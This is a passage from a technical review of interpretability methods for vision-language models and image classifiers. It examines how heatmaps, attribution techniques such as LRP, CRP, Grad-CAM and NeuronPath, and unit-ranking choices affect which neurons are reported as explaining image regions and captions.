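2. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages.
3. They average the maps of the top $k$ units and lay the result over the image.
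4. They keep the pixels above the 95th percentile as a binary mask.

The procedure needs a grid of image positions inside the language model. LLaVA has one, but InstructBLIP passes only 32 image vectors to its language model, so Pan and colleagues drew heatmaps for LLaVA alone.

In their example, a photograph of a smiling man in a yellow hat, the map hardly changed as $k$ rose from 1 to 1,000. They take this as a sign that the units reliably pick out the relevant area. But a thousand units are unlikely to respond to the same thing, so the map might instead show patches where many units are active regardless of what they detect. A heatmap of random units from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

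Pan and colleagues also shuffled the patch vectors before passing them to the language model, and the top units stayed largely the same. They present this as evidence that the units respond to content rather than position. It also means that the selection of units carries little information about location, which comes almost entirely from the heatmap.

The GPT-J study uses heatmaps as well. When Schwettmann and colleagues test whether their units match objects, they set the per-patch scores aside and use activations. They arrange a unit's 196 activations in a 14 by 14 grid, enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels and apply a threshold to get a mask $M$. They then compare the mask with the outline $O$ that human annotators drew around the object in COCO, a large collection of labeled photographs. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together:

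$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap O|}{|M \cup O|}$$

The test used images with a single annotated object, from 12 object categories. In all 12, the masks of high-scoring units matched the object better than the masks of random units from the same layers.

The supplement gives IoU values for individual units on eight images, ranging from 0.06 to 0.68. Units on the same image can differ greatly. On one image, unit 3132 in layer 6 scored 0.56 and unit 6130 in layer 1 scored 0.08. On three of the eight images, the same unit appears twice with the same IoU. This would happen if the unit had ranked highly at two patches, because its mask is the same for both.

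### How high the overlap can go

An IoU of 0.15 looks poor, but it can be close to the maximum. Suppose the mask covers a share $m$ of the image and the object a share $f$. The intersection cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger, so

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, f)}{\max(m, f)}$$

A mask that keeps the top 5% of pixels has $m = 0.05$, or about ten patches. For any larger object, the ceiling is $0.05/f$. The table shows the effect for four object sizes. The chance column assumes the mask falls on the object only in proportion to the object's size.

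| Object's share of the image | Chance | IoU if 80% of the mask is on the object | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A unit whose mask is equally accurate in every row would appear excellent at detecting small objects and useless at detecting large ones. The share of the mask that lies on the object would be a useful second measure, although its chance level also depends on the object's size.

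Whether this ceiling applies to the GPT-J results depends on the threshold Schwettmann and colleagues used, which they describe as "above the 0.95 percentile". Taken literally, this would keep about 99% of the pixels, and every unit would have nearly the same IoU on a given image. IoUs of 0.56 and 0.08 on one image rule that out, so they must mean the 95th percentile.

The percentile could still refer to activations in one image or in many. If they took it within each image, as their wording suggests, every mask covers 5% of its image. An IoU of 0.68 is then possible only if the object covers between 3.4% and 7.4% of the image, the area of a square with sides of 41 to 61 pixels. Masks on two of the eight images scored 0.68, so both images would have to show objects of about that size. If they instead set the threshold from a unit's activations over many images, the mask could be larger on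 an image that activates the unit strongly, and a larger object could reach the same score. They do not report object sizes, so the published scores fit either method.

A threshold set within each image gives every unit a mask of the same size, even a unit that is barely active anywhere, so the mask does not show how strongly the unit responded.

The comparison with random units is still fair with a fixed mask size, because the maximum possible result on a given image is the same for both groups. But units that are active on any prominent object would also outperform random units in this test. The result supports the claim that high-scoring units tend to be more active on the object than elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the object caused the activation.

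### Why the active patch may not hold the cause

An activation's position in a deep layer is its place in a grid of vectors, and each vector can depend on much more of the image than the square it corresponds to.

In a convolutional network, the part of the image that can influence one activation is its receptive field. A filter of 3 by 3 in the first layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. A second such filter combines three neighboring positions in each direction, so its field is 5 pixels wide. In general, the width after layer $\ell$ is

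$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\, j_{\ell-1}$$

where $k_\ell$ is the filter's width and $j_{\ell-1}$ is the distance in pixels between neighboring positions in the layer below. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid by merging neighboring positions, double this distance each time in many networks, so the field grows faster in later layers.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a common image classifier, produces a 14 by 14 grid of activations from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Applying the formula to the network's 13 convolutional layers and the four pooling layers between them gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide. A heatmap assigns each activation to a square 16 pixels wide, but the activation can depend on an area about 150 times as large. Many units respond mainly to what is near the center of that area, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

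A single attention block in a vision transformer can move information from any patch to any other, so the receptive field can cover the whole image from the first layer instead of growing gradually. In the GPT-J system, this mixing happens twice, first among all patches in BEIT and then from earlier positions to later ones in GPT-J's attention blocks.

### Tracing an activation back to the image

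To find what caused a unit's activation, researchers can divide the credit for it among the parts of the image. They choose an image, a unit and usually the position where the unit is most active, then compute a map of the pixels or patches that raised or lowered the activation. They can compute this map with integrated gradients or with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a value backwards through the network one layer at a time.

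Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule of LRP. Suppose unit $j$ receives $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ from each unit $i$ below it, and these contributions add up to $z_j$. The rule gives unit $i$ the following share of unit $j$'s relevance $R_j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

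For example, if two inputs contribute $+6$ and $-1$, the unit's value is 5. If the unit's relevance is also 5, the rule assigns 6 to the first input and $-1$ to the second, then repeats the division in the layer below. The total remains 5 at every layer. The division becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are $+6$ and $-5.9$, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into $+60$ and $-59$. Researchers use modified versions of the rule to limit this problem.

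Gradient times activation can serve the same purpose. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of a later layer's value with respect to that activation. In a linear network, these products would add up exactly to the later value. To test how closely this holds in real image classifiers, they compared each of 20 class logits with the sum of its products across the ImageNet validation images. The two correlated almost perfectly when the products came from most intermediate layers, but the correlation fell sharply when they came from the pixels or the earliest layers.

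Tracing a value back to an intermediate layer therefore seems safer than tracing it all the way to the pixels, at least with this formula. But each position in an intermediate layer has its own receptive field, so the location in the image is less precise. Even if the contributions add up to the correct total, they may be divided incorrectly among the positions.

Hamblin and colleagues then separated the positive products from the negative ones for a unit that appears to detect curves in the classifier InceptionV1. Some photographs contained one curve that raised the unit's activation and another, elsewhere in the image, that lowered it. In others, both effects came from the same place. An activation near zero can result from two strong influences that cancel or from a plain patch of color that has no effect, and a heatmap of activations shows the same value for both.

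In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) compared active and causal locations directly. For each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, they trained a sparse autoencoder on 500 million image patches. They studied the autoencoder's features rather than the network's own units. Their method, CaFE, uses a version of LRP, adapted to attention, to find the patches that caused a feature's activation.

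A feature labeled "Despair" activated most strongly on a patch of background floor. The tracing method attributed that activation mainly to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the feature was active only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Another feature, for a roaring face, responded only when eyes and a nose were present as well as an open mouth. Someone who labeled either feature from its most active patch would have missed part of what it responds to.

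To test the maps, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original in order of importance, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. Patches that the tracing method ranked highly restored it faster than the patches where the feature had been most active. This held across the layers they tested, and the tracing method did modestly better even for features whose active patches were in the right place.

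The insertion test shows which patches are enough to produce the activation, but it uses mostly blank images, unlike any the network was trained on. The comparison also somewhat favors the tracing method, which is designed to predict exactly what the test measures.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the traced cause. Such features were rare before layer 9, and the few found there were active only at the class token, an extra position that corresponds to no patch. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of them had abstract meanings, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

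So in this sample the active location was roughly right for most features, even in the worst layer. The 14% figure is based on 100 features and on human judgment that Han and colleagues describe as subjective, with the traced map taken as the correct answer. The rate for MLP units in GPT-J could be quite different, since their inputs have passed through two networks. Schwettmann and colleagues did not trace their units' activations back to the image, and they say they have not investigated how units build concepts from earlier representations.

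Even a correct location can leave a unit's meaning unclear, because several features may be active in the same place, such as one for a pattern's texture and another for its color. For these cases, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) proposes changing a feature's strength inside the network and reconstructing an image from the result. For example, if a pattern's stripes fade but its color stays, the feature represented the stripes. The method depends on the quality of the reconstruction, but it can separate features that a heatmap would place on the same pixels.

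### Starting from a region

The remaining procedure reverses the order of work. The researcher chooses a region first and then ranks units by their part in it.

Achtibat and colleagues do this with concept relevance propagation (CRP), which adds one step to LRP. They start from a class output and pass its relevance backwards. At a chosen layer, they set the relevance of every unit except one to zero, then continue the backward pass to the pixels. The resulting map shows which pixels supported the class through that unit. They repeat this for other units, add up each map's values inside the region and rank the units by the totals.

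CRP differs from tracing a unit's activation because it starts at the output, so a unit can respond strongly to an object and still have an empty map if the class does not depend on it. Achtibat and colleagues examined four filters in a VGG-16 network that were all active on the buttons of laptops and remote controls. For a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance, a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The activation heatmaps for each picture were partly alike, so they would have placed all four filters in the same region without showing that some counted against the class.

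Achtibat and colleagues build what they call a concept atlas by repeating the ranking for every part of an image. They divide the image into super-pixels, which are small areas of similar neighboring pixels, and mark each with its highest-ranking units. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary attribution map highlighted various parts of the bird, especially its head. The atlas placed units for red spots and black eyes at the head and units for dots over the upper body. The red-spot unit also ranked second in the tail, which had a red stripe, so one unit can recur in separate regions that share a feature.

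The region can also be one that should not affect the classification. In a photograph of a safe, the attribution map highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the filters of one late layer for that band alone and found that the top filters responded to thin white strokes, mainly in lettering. They then set the top 20 filters to zero one after another. These filters had helped the classification, but the network could still recognize the safe without them.

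One of those filters, number 361, was also relevant to several other classes whose images often had watermarks, including whistles, mops and can openers. In other images the network used it legitimately, to recognize a puma's whiskers or a spider's web. So the top unit for the watermark was not specific to watermarks, and deleting it could harm the other classes.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They asked participants to judge whether a black border around an image had affected a classifier. With CRP maps and example images, participants recognized an effect in 89% of the cases where the border had one and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the cases where it had none. The next best method, Grad-CAM, gave 75% and 53%. Participants who used integrated gradients did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence. They saw a single map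 of pixels, not scores for units, so this result is not evidence against the unit scores.

HINT, short for Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer, also begins with regions, but it finds them inside the network. Wang, Lee and Qi, in *HINT*, use the following steps:

1. They pass images of a concept, such as "bird", through a convolutional network and record the activations in one layer.
2. They calculate how sensitive the output for the concept is to each activation, combine the values at each position and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.
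3. Positions with a value of at least 0.5 become the "responsible region", and the rest become background.
4. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the concept's positions from those of other concepts and the background.
5. They score each unit by its Shapley value, which is based on how much the classifier's output changes when the unit joins random groups of other units.

The output is a table of scores for every unit and concept. The Shapley value gives credit to units that are useful only in combination, which ablating units one at a time can miss. But the formula takes absolute values, so a unit that consistently lowers the classifier's confidence can also score highly.

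The choice of region matters more here because HINT takes the region from the network's own sensitivity. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize horses would place some of the grass in the "horse" region, so a high score ties a unit to whatever the network uses for the concept, not necessarily to the object. Wang and colleagues need no human outlines, however, so they can easily apply the method to many concepts.

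In one layer of the classifier VGG-19, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", which is reasonable because these categories are nested. Birds and cars also shared units, and the classifier for birds responded to the wheels of a car. These scores measure a unit's contribution to a concept over many images, so they do not show that the unit mattered to a particular region of one photograph.

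In 2024, Fang, Bi and colleagues, in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced NAM, which does use a segmented object. The object is in an image that the model generates, however, and not in the photograph it receives. They studied GILL, a system in which a language model can pass its last hidden state to an image generator. Given a photograph and a request for a similar picture, the procedure works as follows:

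1. GILL generates a new image, for instance a dog on a lawn.
2. A segmentation model, EVA02, marks the dog in the new image.
3. An attribution tool for image generators estimates how much each of the $H$ numbers in the language model's last hidden state contributed to the marked area. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these estimates form a list of weights $r$.
4. Each MLP unit gets a direct score, $s_k = a_k\,(w_{\text{out}}^k \cdot r)$, where $a_k$ is its activation. This is the unit's addition to the hidden state, weighted by what mattered to the dog.
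5. The final score compares the direct score with the unit's activation and keeps the larger of the two after rescaling:

$$\hat{s}_k = \max\left\{\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\; \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\right\}$$

The sums run over all units in all layers. Fang and colleagues include the activation to allow for indirect effects without calculating gradients.

That choice weakens the link to the region because the activation term does not contain $r$. A unit that ranks highly because of its activation gets the same score whether the researcher marks the dog or the lawn. The weights in $r$ are also never negative, so the direct score cannot show whether a number in the hidden state supports the dog or works against it.

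Fang and colleagues tested the selected units mainly by comparing the words those units favor with the images and captions. On agreement between those words and the generated image, NAM's units scored 0.613, compared with 0.580 for units chosen by activation alone and 0.394 for gradient times activation. The reported spread was about 0.05 for both NAM and activation, so the gain over activation is small. Their ablation study compares the parts of the scoring formula but not the results with and without segmentation, so it is unclear how much the marked region contributed.

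NAM identifies units that helped draw the dog, but those units need not have responded to a dog in the input. A closer equivalent for a captioning model would be to segment the photograph itself and add up each unit's per-patch scores inside the outline. A related approach uses a sparse autoencoder's features in place of the model's own units. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that lets a user select patches in an image and uses the autoencoder's features to find similar examples in other images. These examples can suggest what the patches have in common with the other images, but similarity alone does not show that a feature influenced the model's output.

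## Choosing the top units across layers

For one image, GPT-J's scores form a table with a row for each unit and a column for each patch. A published list shows perhaps 20 entries from that table. To make it, researchers must decide whether to rank whole units or unit-patch pairs, how to combine a unit's scores from different patches, whether to rank all layers together, where to cut the list, and whether to drop units they cannot interpret. Any of these decisions can change which units appear, even when the scores stay the same.

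### Combining the patches

Suppose an image has four patches and four units have these scores:

| Unit | Scores at the four patches | Maximum | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.5, 0.45, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.8, −0.7, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Ranking by the maximum puts the first three units in the order A, C, B, and ranking by the sum reverses it to B, C, A. For gradient times activation, the sum estimates the effect of switching the unit off everywhere, while the maximum estimates the effect of switching it off only at its most important patch. Neither order is wrong, since unit A could detect a small object and unit B could detect sky.

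Unit D raises the target at one patch and lowers it at another. It ranks second of the four by maximum and last by sum. Switching it off everywhere would barely change the target, but switching it off at the first patch alone would lower the target by about 0.8. Summing absolute values keeps such a unit near the top of the ranking, but the total no longer predicts the result of any ablation. Noise also builds up in this total. A unit that scores 0.01 or −0.01 at random on each of 196 patches would reach 1.96, more than any unit in the table, while its plain sum would usually lie within 0.3 of zero.

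If we rank unit-patch pairs instead, the top four in the table belong to A, D, C and C again, so B is missing despite having the largest sum. Schwettmann and colleagues rank pairs in their published lists, so one unit can appear several times. When Pan, Cao and colleagues apply the GPT-J method to other models in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2024), the published version of their 2023 study, they keep only each unit's highest score. This removes the repetition but still favors units with a strong effect at one patch. Their own score, direct contribution, doesn't need this step because it uses only the last position of the text.

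The scores also depend on whether gradients are averaged before they are multiplied by activations. Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting image regions, averages a unit's gradients over all positions first. If a unit's activations at two positions are 0 and 1 and its gradients there are 1 and 0, multiplying position by position gives 0 at both. Averaging the gradients first gives 0.5 at the second position, where the unit has no effect on the target.

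Rao, Böhle and Schiele found this error in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, using a test with a known answer. They arranged four images in a grid and gave each its own classification head, so that no image could affect another's output. Two of the images showed the same class, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have influenced the output being explained. Methods that multiplied at each position gave the disconnected images no credit.

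### Where to cut the list

Schwettmann and colleagues use different values of $k$ for different purposes. They show five units per image in a figure and 20 pairs in their longer lists. They also count how many of the top 100 units come from each layer, and they ablate up to 6,400 units, which is only 1.4% of the model's total.

A fixed $k$ ignores how quickly the scores fall. Over the top 20 pairs, the scores drop from 0.0214 to 0.0048 for a sample image whose top units favor words about animals, but only from 0.0039 to 0.0026 for another whose top units favor words about sports. A threshold of 0.005 would keep 18 pairs for the first image and none for the second. A threshold of half the highest score would keep 3 for the first and all 20 for the second, probably along with many lower-ranked pairs. In the sports image, the first unit's score is only 1.5 times the twentieth's, so there is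 little reason to single out the first unit as the explanation.

The ablations also suggest that short lists leave out units that matter. Schwettmann and colleagues show how the captions for eight sample images change as they switch off more of the top units. Removing 50 units changed five of the captions, for example from "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake". The other three changed only at 100, 200 and 800 units. In the 800-unit case, an image of a cake with a message on it, a list of 20 units would contain only a small part of what supports the caption.

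### The readability filter

Many of GPT-J's top units promote word fragments or punctuation, so Schwettmann and colleagues keep only interpretable units for some analyses. They multiply a unit's output weights by the unembedding matrix and keep the unit if at least seven of the ten highest-scoring tokens are English dictionary words of three or more letters. About half of the top 100 units pass. They do not report the pass rate for randomly chosen units, so it is unclear whether high-scoring units are unusually interpretable.

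With the filter, the researchers could compare a unit's words with the image. The remaining units' words had a CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the words were paired with random images and 23.62 for the finished captions. This is evidence that readable top units tend to favor relevant words, but the comparison excludes the half of the units that the filter removed.

Some of the removed units have very high scores. In one sample image, the highest-scoring unit is unit 927 in layer 10, whose five strongest tokens are "onds", "rog", "lys", "arrow" and "ond". Only one of these is an ordinary word, so at most six of its top ten tokens can be, short of the required seven. Readers who see only the filtered list won't know that the highest-scoring unit had no obvious meaning.

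A unit can have a clear role even if the tokens it favors are unreadable. An early unit may add a vector that only later layers turn into a word. Also, when the noun has several tokens, the target can itself be a fragment. A unit that favors that fragment and similar ones would contribute to the noun but still fail the test.

A unit can pass the test without being relevant to the image, because the filter checks only spelling. For the sports image, one of the top 20 pairs belongs to unit 8219 in layer 5, which favors "portion", "regime", "sector", "situation" and "component". These are all dictionary words, but they have no evident connection with sport.

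The sample captions give a rough idea of how much the unreadable units matter. Removing the top 50 units changed five of the eight captions with the full list, but three with the list filtered to readable units. Some difference is expected, because the filtered list includes lower-scoring units to reach 50. The cake caption showed the opposite pattern, changing after 100 readable units were removed but only after 800 from the full list. Eight images are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to treat the unreadable units as noise.

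Ranking units by direct contribution favors readable ones, because a unit scores higher when its output weights match the target token. Pan and colleagues used BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, to compare the words of the top ten units with the noun they were meant to explain. In LLaVA, units chosen by direct contribution scored 0.794, those chosen by the GPT-J method 0.652 and those chosen by activation 0.236. They take this as evidence that their method identifies meaningful units more precisely. But direct contribution selects for almost the same property that the test measures, so the result does not show that these units contributed more to the caption.

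### Comparing scores from different layers

Ranking units from all layers in a single list makes sense only if a score of 0.005 means the same thing in layer 5 as in layer 20. This assumption is partly justified for gradient times activation, since every score estimates a change in the same logit, but not for activation alone. Suppose one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's and its output weights are ten times as small. Both layers add equally to the residual stream, but ranking by activation would fill the list with units from the first layer, while ranking by gradient would favor the second. Gradient times activation avoids both problems because the differences in scale cancel when the two are multiplied.

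Normalization complicates the comparison further. Transformers typically divide the residual stream by a measure of its current size before each block uses it. If the stream grows as layers add to it, a vector of a given length has less effect late in the network than early on. The gradient reflects this, but Pan and colleagues leave normalization out of their formula. Dividing by the stream's final size would not change their ranking, because it scales every unit's contribution equally. However, normalization also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which can favor some units over others.

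A layer 5 unit's effect passes through more non-linear steps than a layer 25 unit's, so its score, a linear estimate of that effect, is more prone to error. Late units are at a disadvantage at image patches because few attention blocks remain to carry their output to the caption.

A ranking over all layers can also count the same signal more than once. Suppose an early unit detects an animal, a middle unit responds only to the early one, and a late unit responds only to the middle one and raises the logit of "horse" by 1. If each step is linear, gradient times activation gives all three units a score of 1. The scores add up to 3 although the logit rose by 1, and the same signal takes up three places on the list. Each score correctly predicts the effect of ablating that unit alone, since removing any of the three breaks the chain. But readers can't tell from the list that the units form a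 chain rather than three independent sources of evidence. Direct contribution avoids the repetition by crediting only the last unit.

Ranking units within each layer avoids comparing scores across layers, but it selects units from every layer, however low its scores. Taking the top five units from each of GPT-J's 28 layers would give 140 units, including five from the last layer, where every score at an image patch is zero. Dividing each score by the highest in its layer has a similar drawback, because it gives the top unit in an unimportant layer the same score as the top unit in any other.

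Depth can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the small part of the network that follows, but apply gradient times input at the pixels, where it explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues compared methods at the same layers of the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18. They combined four images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. At the pixels, the gradient-based methods did little better than spreading the attribution evenly over the grid. At the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM.

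Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer at which researchers had applied it. Rao and colleagues scored image regions in convolutional networks, not units in transformers, but a comparison of unit scores can mislead for the same reason if one method mostly selects early units and the other mostly selects late ones.

### Where the top units are

In GPT-J, most of the top 100 units per image come from layers 5 to 10 of 28. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation from image to language happens in the earlier layers. Pan and colleagues found their top units mainly in the higher layers of the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. Both groups count each unit once, even if it ranks highly for many images.

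We would expect a difference in this direction from the scores alone, because scoring at the image patches disadvantages late units and direct contribution leaves out the indirect effects of early ones.

One example from Pan and colleagues holds the model constant. For a photograph of a church, they list the top three units for the word "church" under both scores. The table gives the layers of those units, numbered from 0:

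| Model | Number of layers | Gradient times activation | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40 | 24, 9, 20 | 31, 34, 39 |
| InstructBLIP | 32 | 28, 4, 17 | 29, 27, 21 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32 | 15, 19, 13 | 25, 29, 31 |

In all three models, direct contribution selects units in later layers, on average, than the gradient-based score does, so the choice of score probably explains much of the disagreement. But this comparison uses only three units per score for a single image, and the gradient-based units are not concentrated in layers as early as those in GPT-J. Pan and colleagues computed both scores for many images but report the full distribution over layers only for direct contribution.

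The model can matter just as much. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers with almost the same 12-layer architecture. One had learned from labeled images, and the other had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. For each image, the study selected the five units with the highest integrated gradients, varying one unit at a time. The distributions of these units over layers were almost inverted between the two models, so training alone can move the top units to a different part of a network.

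GPT-J and LLaVA differ in their training, image encoders and number of layers. To separate the effect of the score from that of the model, researchers would have to apply both scores to both systems and compare the full distributions. Until then, "layers 5 to 10" describes where the top units fall under one score in one model, which is weak evidence about where vision-language models in general turn images into words.

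### Selecting units jointly

Wang and colleagues propose NeuronPath, which selects one MLP unit from each layer and scores the whole set together instead of ranking units one at a time. In the earlier example of two units feeding a capped output, removing either unit alone barely reduced the output, but removing both eliminated it. A joint score can show that the pair matters.

If a set contains $N$ units with normal activations $\bar a_1, \dots, \bar a_N$, its joint attribution score is

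$$\text{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar a_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar a_1, \dots, \alpha \bar a_N)}{\partial a_l}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the probability of the image's correct class. All the selected units rise together from zero to their normal values as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The search then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, compute the score of every unit alone and keep the best one.
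2. In the next layer, compute the joint score of the units already chosen together with each candidate, and keep the candidate that gives the highest score.
3. Repeat until every layer has supplied one unit.

For a network with 12 layers of 3,072 units, the search evaluates 36,864 sets instead of about $10^{42}$ possible paths. It never revises an earlier choice, so it may miss the best path. It also requires a unit from every layer, on the assumption that information must pass through all of them, but a residual stream can carry information past an MLP unchanged.

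The formula multiplies the sum of the units' activations by the sum of their gradients, whereas the usual integrated gradient for a group multiplies each unit's activation by its own gradient. In the two-unit example, the joint attribution score is 2, while the usual calculation gives 1, the amount lost when both units are removed. A unit with a high activation and no effect can thus gain credit from another unit's gradient. One of the reported scores, for the largest model, is 1.0086, although removing units cannot lower a probability by more than 1. The score may still be useful for choosing units, but it does not measure how much of the output they supplied.

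To test the selected units, Wang and colleagues set them to zero and measured the change in accuracy. They compared NeuronPath with choosing the most active unit in each layer and with Influence Pattern, an earlier method that follows gradients from the input through one unit per layer. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Most active units | Influence Pattern | NeuronPath |
|---|---|---|---|
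| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

NeuronPath had the largest effect on every model, even though it changed only 12 units per image (24 in ViT-L-32). Doubling the units' values instead raised accuracy by 2.04 to 7.28 points. This increase is less surprising because NeuronPath's search, unlike choosing units by activation, uses the correct label to find units that favor the correct class.

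More importantly, Wang and colleagues did not compare NeuronPath with a ranking of single units, by removing the 12 units with the highest individual integrated gradients, either across all layers or one per layer. The results show that NeuronPath finds influential units, but not that scoring units jointly works better than scoring them individually.

A pruning experiment gives some reason to doubt how much the joint score helps. For each class, Wang and colleagues used 40 images to choose five units per layer, set all the other MLP units to zero, and tested the network on ten more images of that class. Accuracy was 54.1% with units chosen by the joint score and 53.2% with units chosen by activation. Since the difference is less than a point, most of the accuracy that remains after pruning cannot be due to the joint score. The experiment also requires knowing the class in advance to decide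 which units to keep.

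## Why the same unit appears for many regions

A unit can recur within an image, by ranking highly at several of its patches, or across images, by ranking highly for several of them. Both kinds of recurrence occur in the sample results for GPT-J, where Schwettmann and colleagues list the 20 highest-scoring unit-patch pairs for each of seven images.

### Repeats in the GPT-J lists

In one of the images, unit 14504 in layer 8 takes five of the 20 places. Its output weights favor words such as "upstairs", "homeowners" and "apartments". The study does not state how the patches are numbered, so the positions below are based on the assumption that numbering starts from 1 at the top left and goes row by row.

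| Patch | Row (of 14) | Column (of 14) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 0.0071 |
| 93 | 7 | 9 | 0.0052 |
| 143 | 11 | 3 | 0.0032 |
| 149 | 11 | 9 | 0.0031 |
| 150 | 11 | 10 | 0.0048 |

If the count starts at 0, each square moves one column to the right. Either way, the unit ranks highly near the top right corner, near the center and at three places lower down, and only patches 149 and 150 touch.

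Other repeats are closer together. In an image whose top units are associated with words about animals, unit 4923 in layer 5 ("birds", "cages", "species") appears at patch 119 and at the patches directly above it and directly to its left. Five of the seven lists contain repeats. These involve 14 units, six of which repeat only at patches that touch. Listing each unit only once per image would reduce the 140 rows to 120.

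In this small sample, the units that appear for the most images are the hardest to interpret. Unit 15864 in layer 9 appears for five of the seven images, and its five strongest tokens are "lihood", "Advertisements" and three strings of punctuation. Three more units appear for three images each, and none has a clear meaning either. The most readable of these is unit 3561 in layer 9, whose strongest tokens include "mix", "CRC", "critically", "gulf" and "mechanically". The two units that appear for two images each are easy to interpret. The strongest tokens are words about exercise for one and words about tennis and tournaments for the other.

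Patches recur as well, such as patch 119, which takes up most rows of the animal image's list. The most frequent patch in each image accounts for between 6 and 19 of its rows, and together these seven patches account for 82 of the 140. The lists use 25 different patches, seven of which appear for two images each. If the patches in each list were drawn at random from the 196, we would expect about two shared patches. Photographers often place their subjects in similar parts of the frame, which could explain the excess, but the model may also favor certain positions.

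### Large objects, whole scenes and shared information

The simplest reason a unit repeats is that an object covers several patches. An object of 80 by 80 pixels covers about 25 patches, and a unit that detects its texture should be active on most of them. The active patches should match the object's outline, although a short list may show only part of it. In the GPT-J list where the top units favor words for water, five units repeat, mostly at two patches in rows 11 and 13 that do not touch. A lake could cover both patches and the space between them, where the scores may have fallen below the cutoff. Such recurrence does not weaken the claim that a unit explains "water" if the claim is about the whole lake.

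A unit may also respond to a scene as a whole, as unit 14504 plausibly does. Other units on its list favor "meals", "sandwiches" and "foods", which would fit a kitchen or dining room. The floor, walls and furniture could each provide some evidence of a home. Such a unit is active on patches that have little in common, and its value at a patch depends on the surroundings. If the same table were in a street market, the unit's value at the table would be lower. The unit could still explain "home" in a caption, but not the table in particular.

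Attention can produce a similar pattern by spreading information from a single object. If a window is the only sign that a photograph shows an apartment, an apartment unit in GPT-J could still be active at patches far from the window. To check, a researcher could paint over the window and see whether the unit's value falls at patches whose pixels have not changed. Painting over any other part of the room should have little effect, whereas the value of a unit that responds to the whole scene would fall slightly each time. If the window is the source, the unit does respond to the concept, but it would be wrong to attribute its activity at distant patches to what those patches show.

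The direction of attention can show which network copied the information between patches. GPT-J's attention moves information only from earlier patches to later ones, such as from patch 13 near the top of an image to patch 150 near the bottom. If painting over an object near the bottom changes a unit's value at a patch near the top, the copying must have happened in BEIT.

### Patches that hold information about the whole image

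Some vision transformers gather image-wide information in a few patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. In its largest version, about 2% of patches, or about four in a grid of 196, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers appeared around the middle layers, usually in plain background areas where a patch looked much like its neighbors.

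Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patch vectors to find out what the outliers contained. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| What the model had to predict | From an ordinary patch | From an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The ImageNet class of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% |

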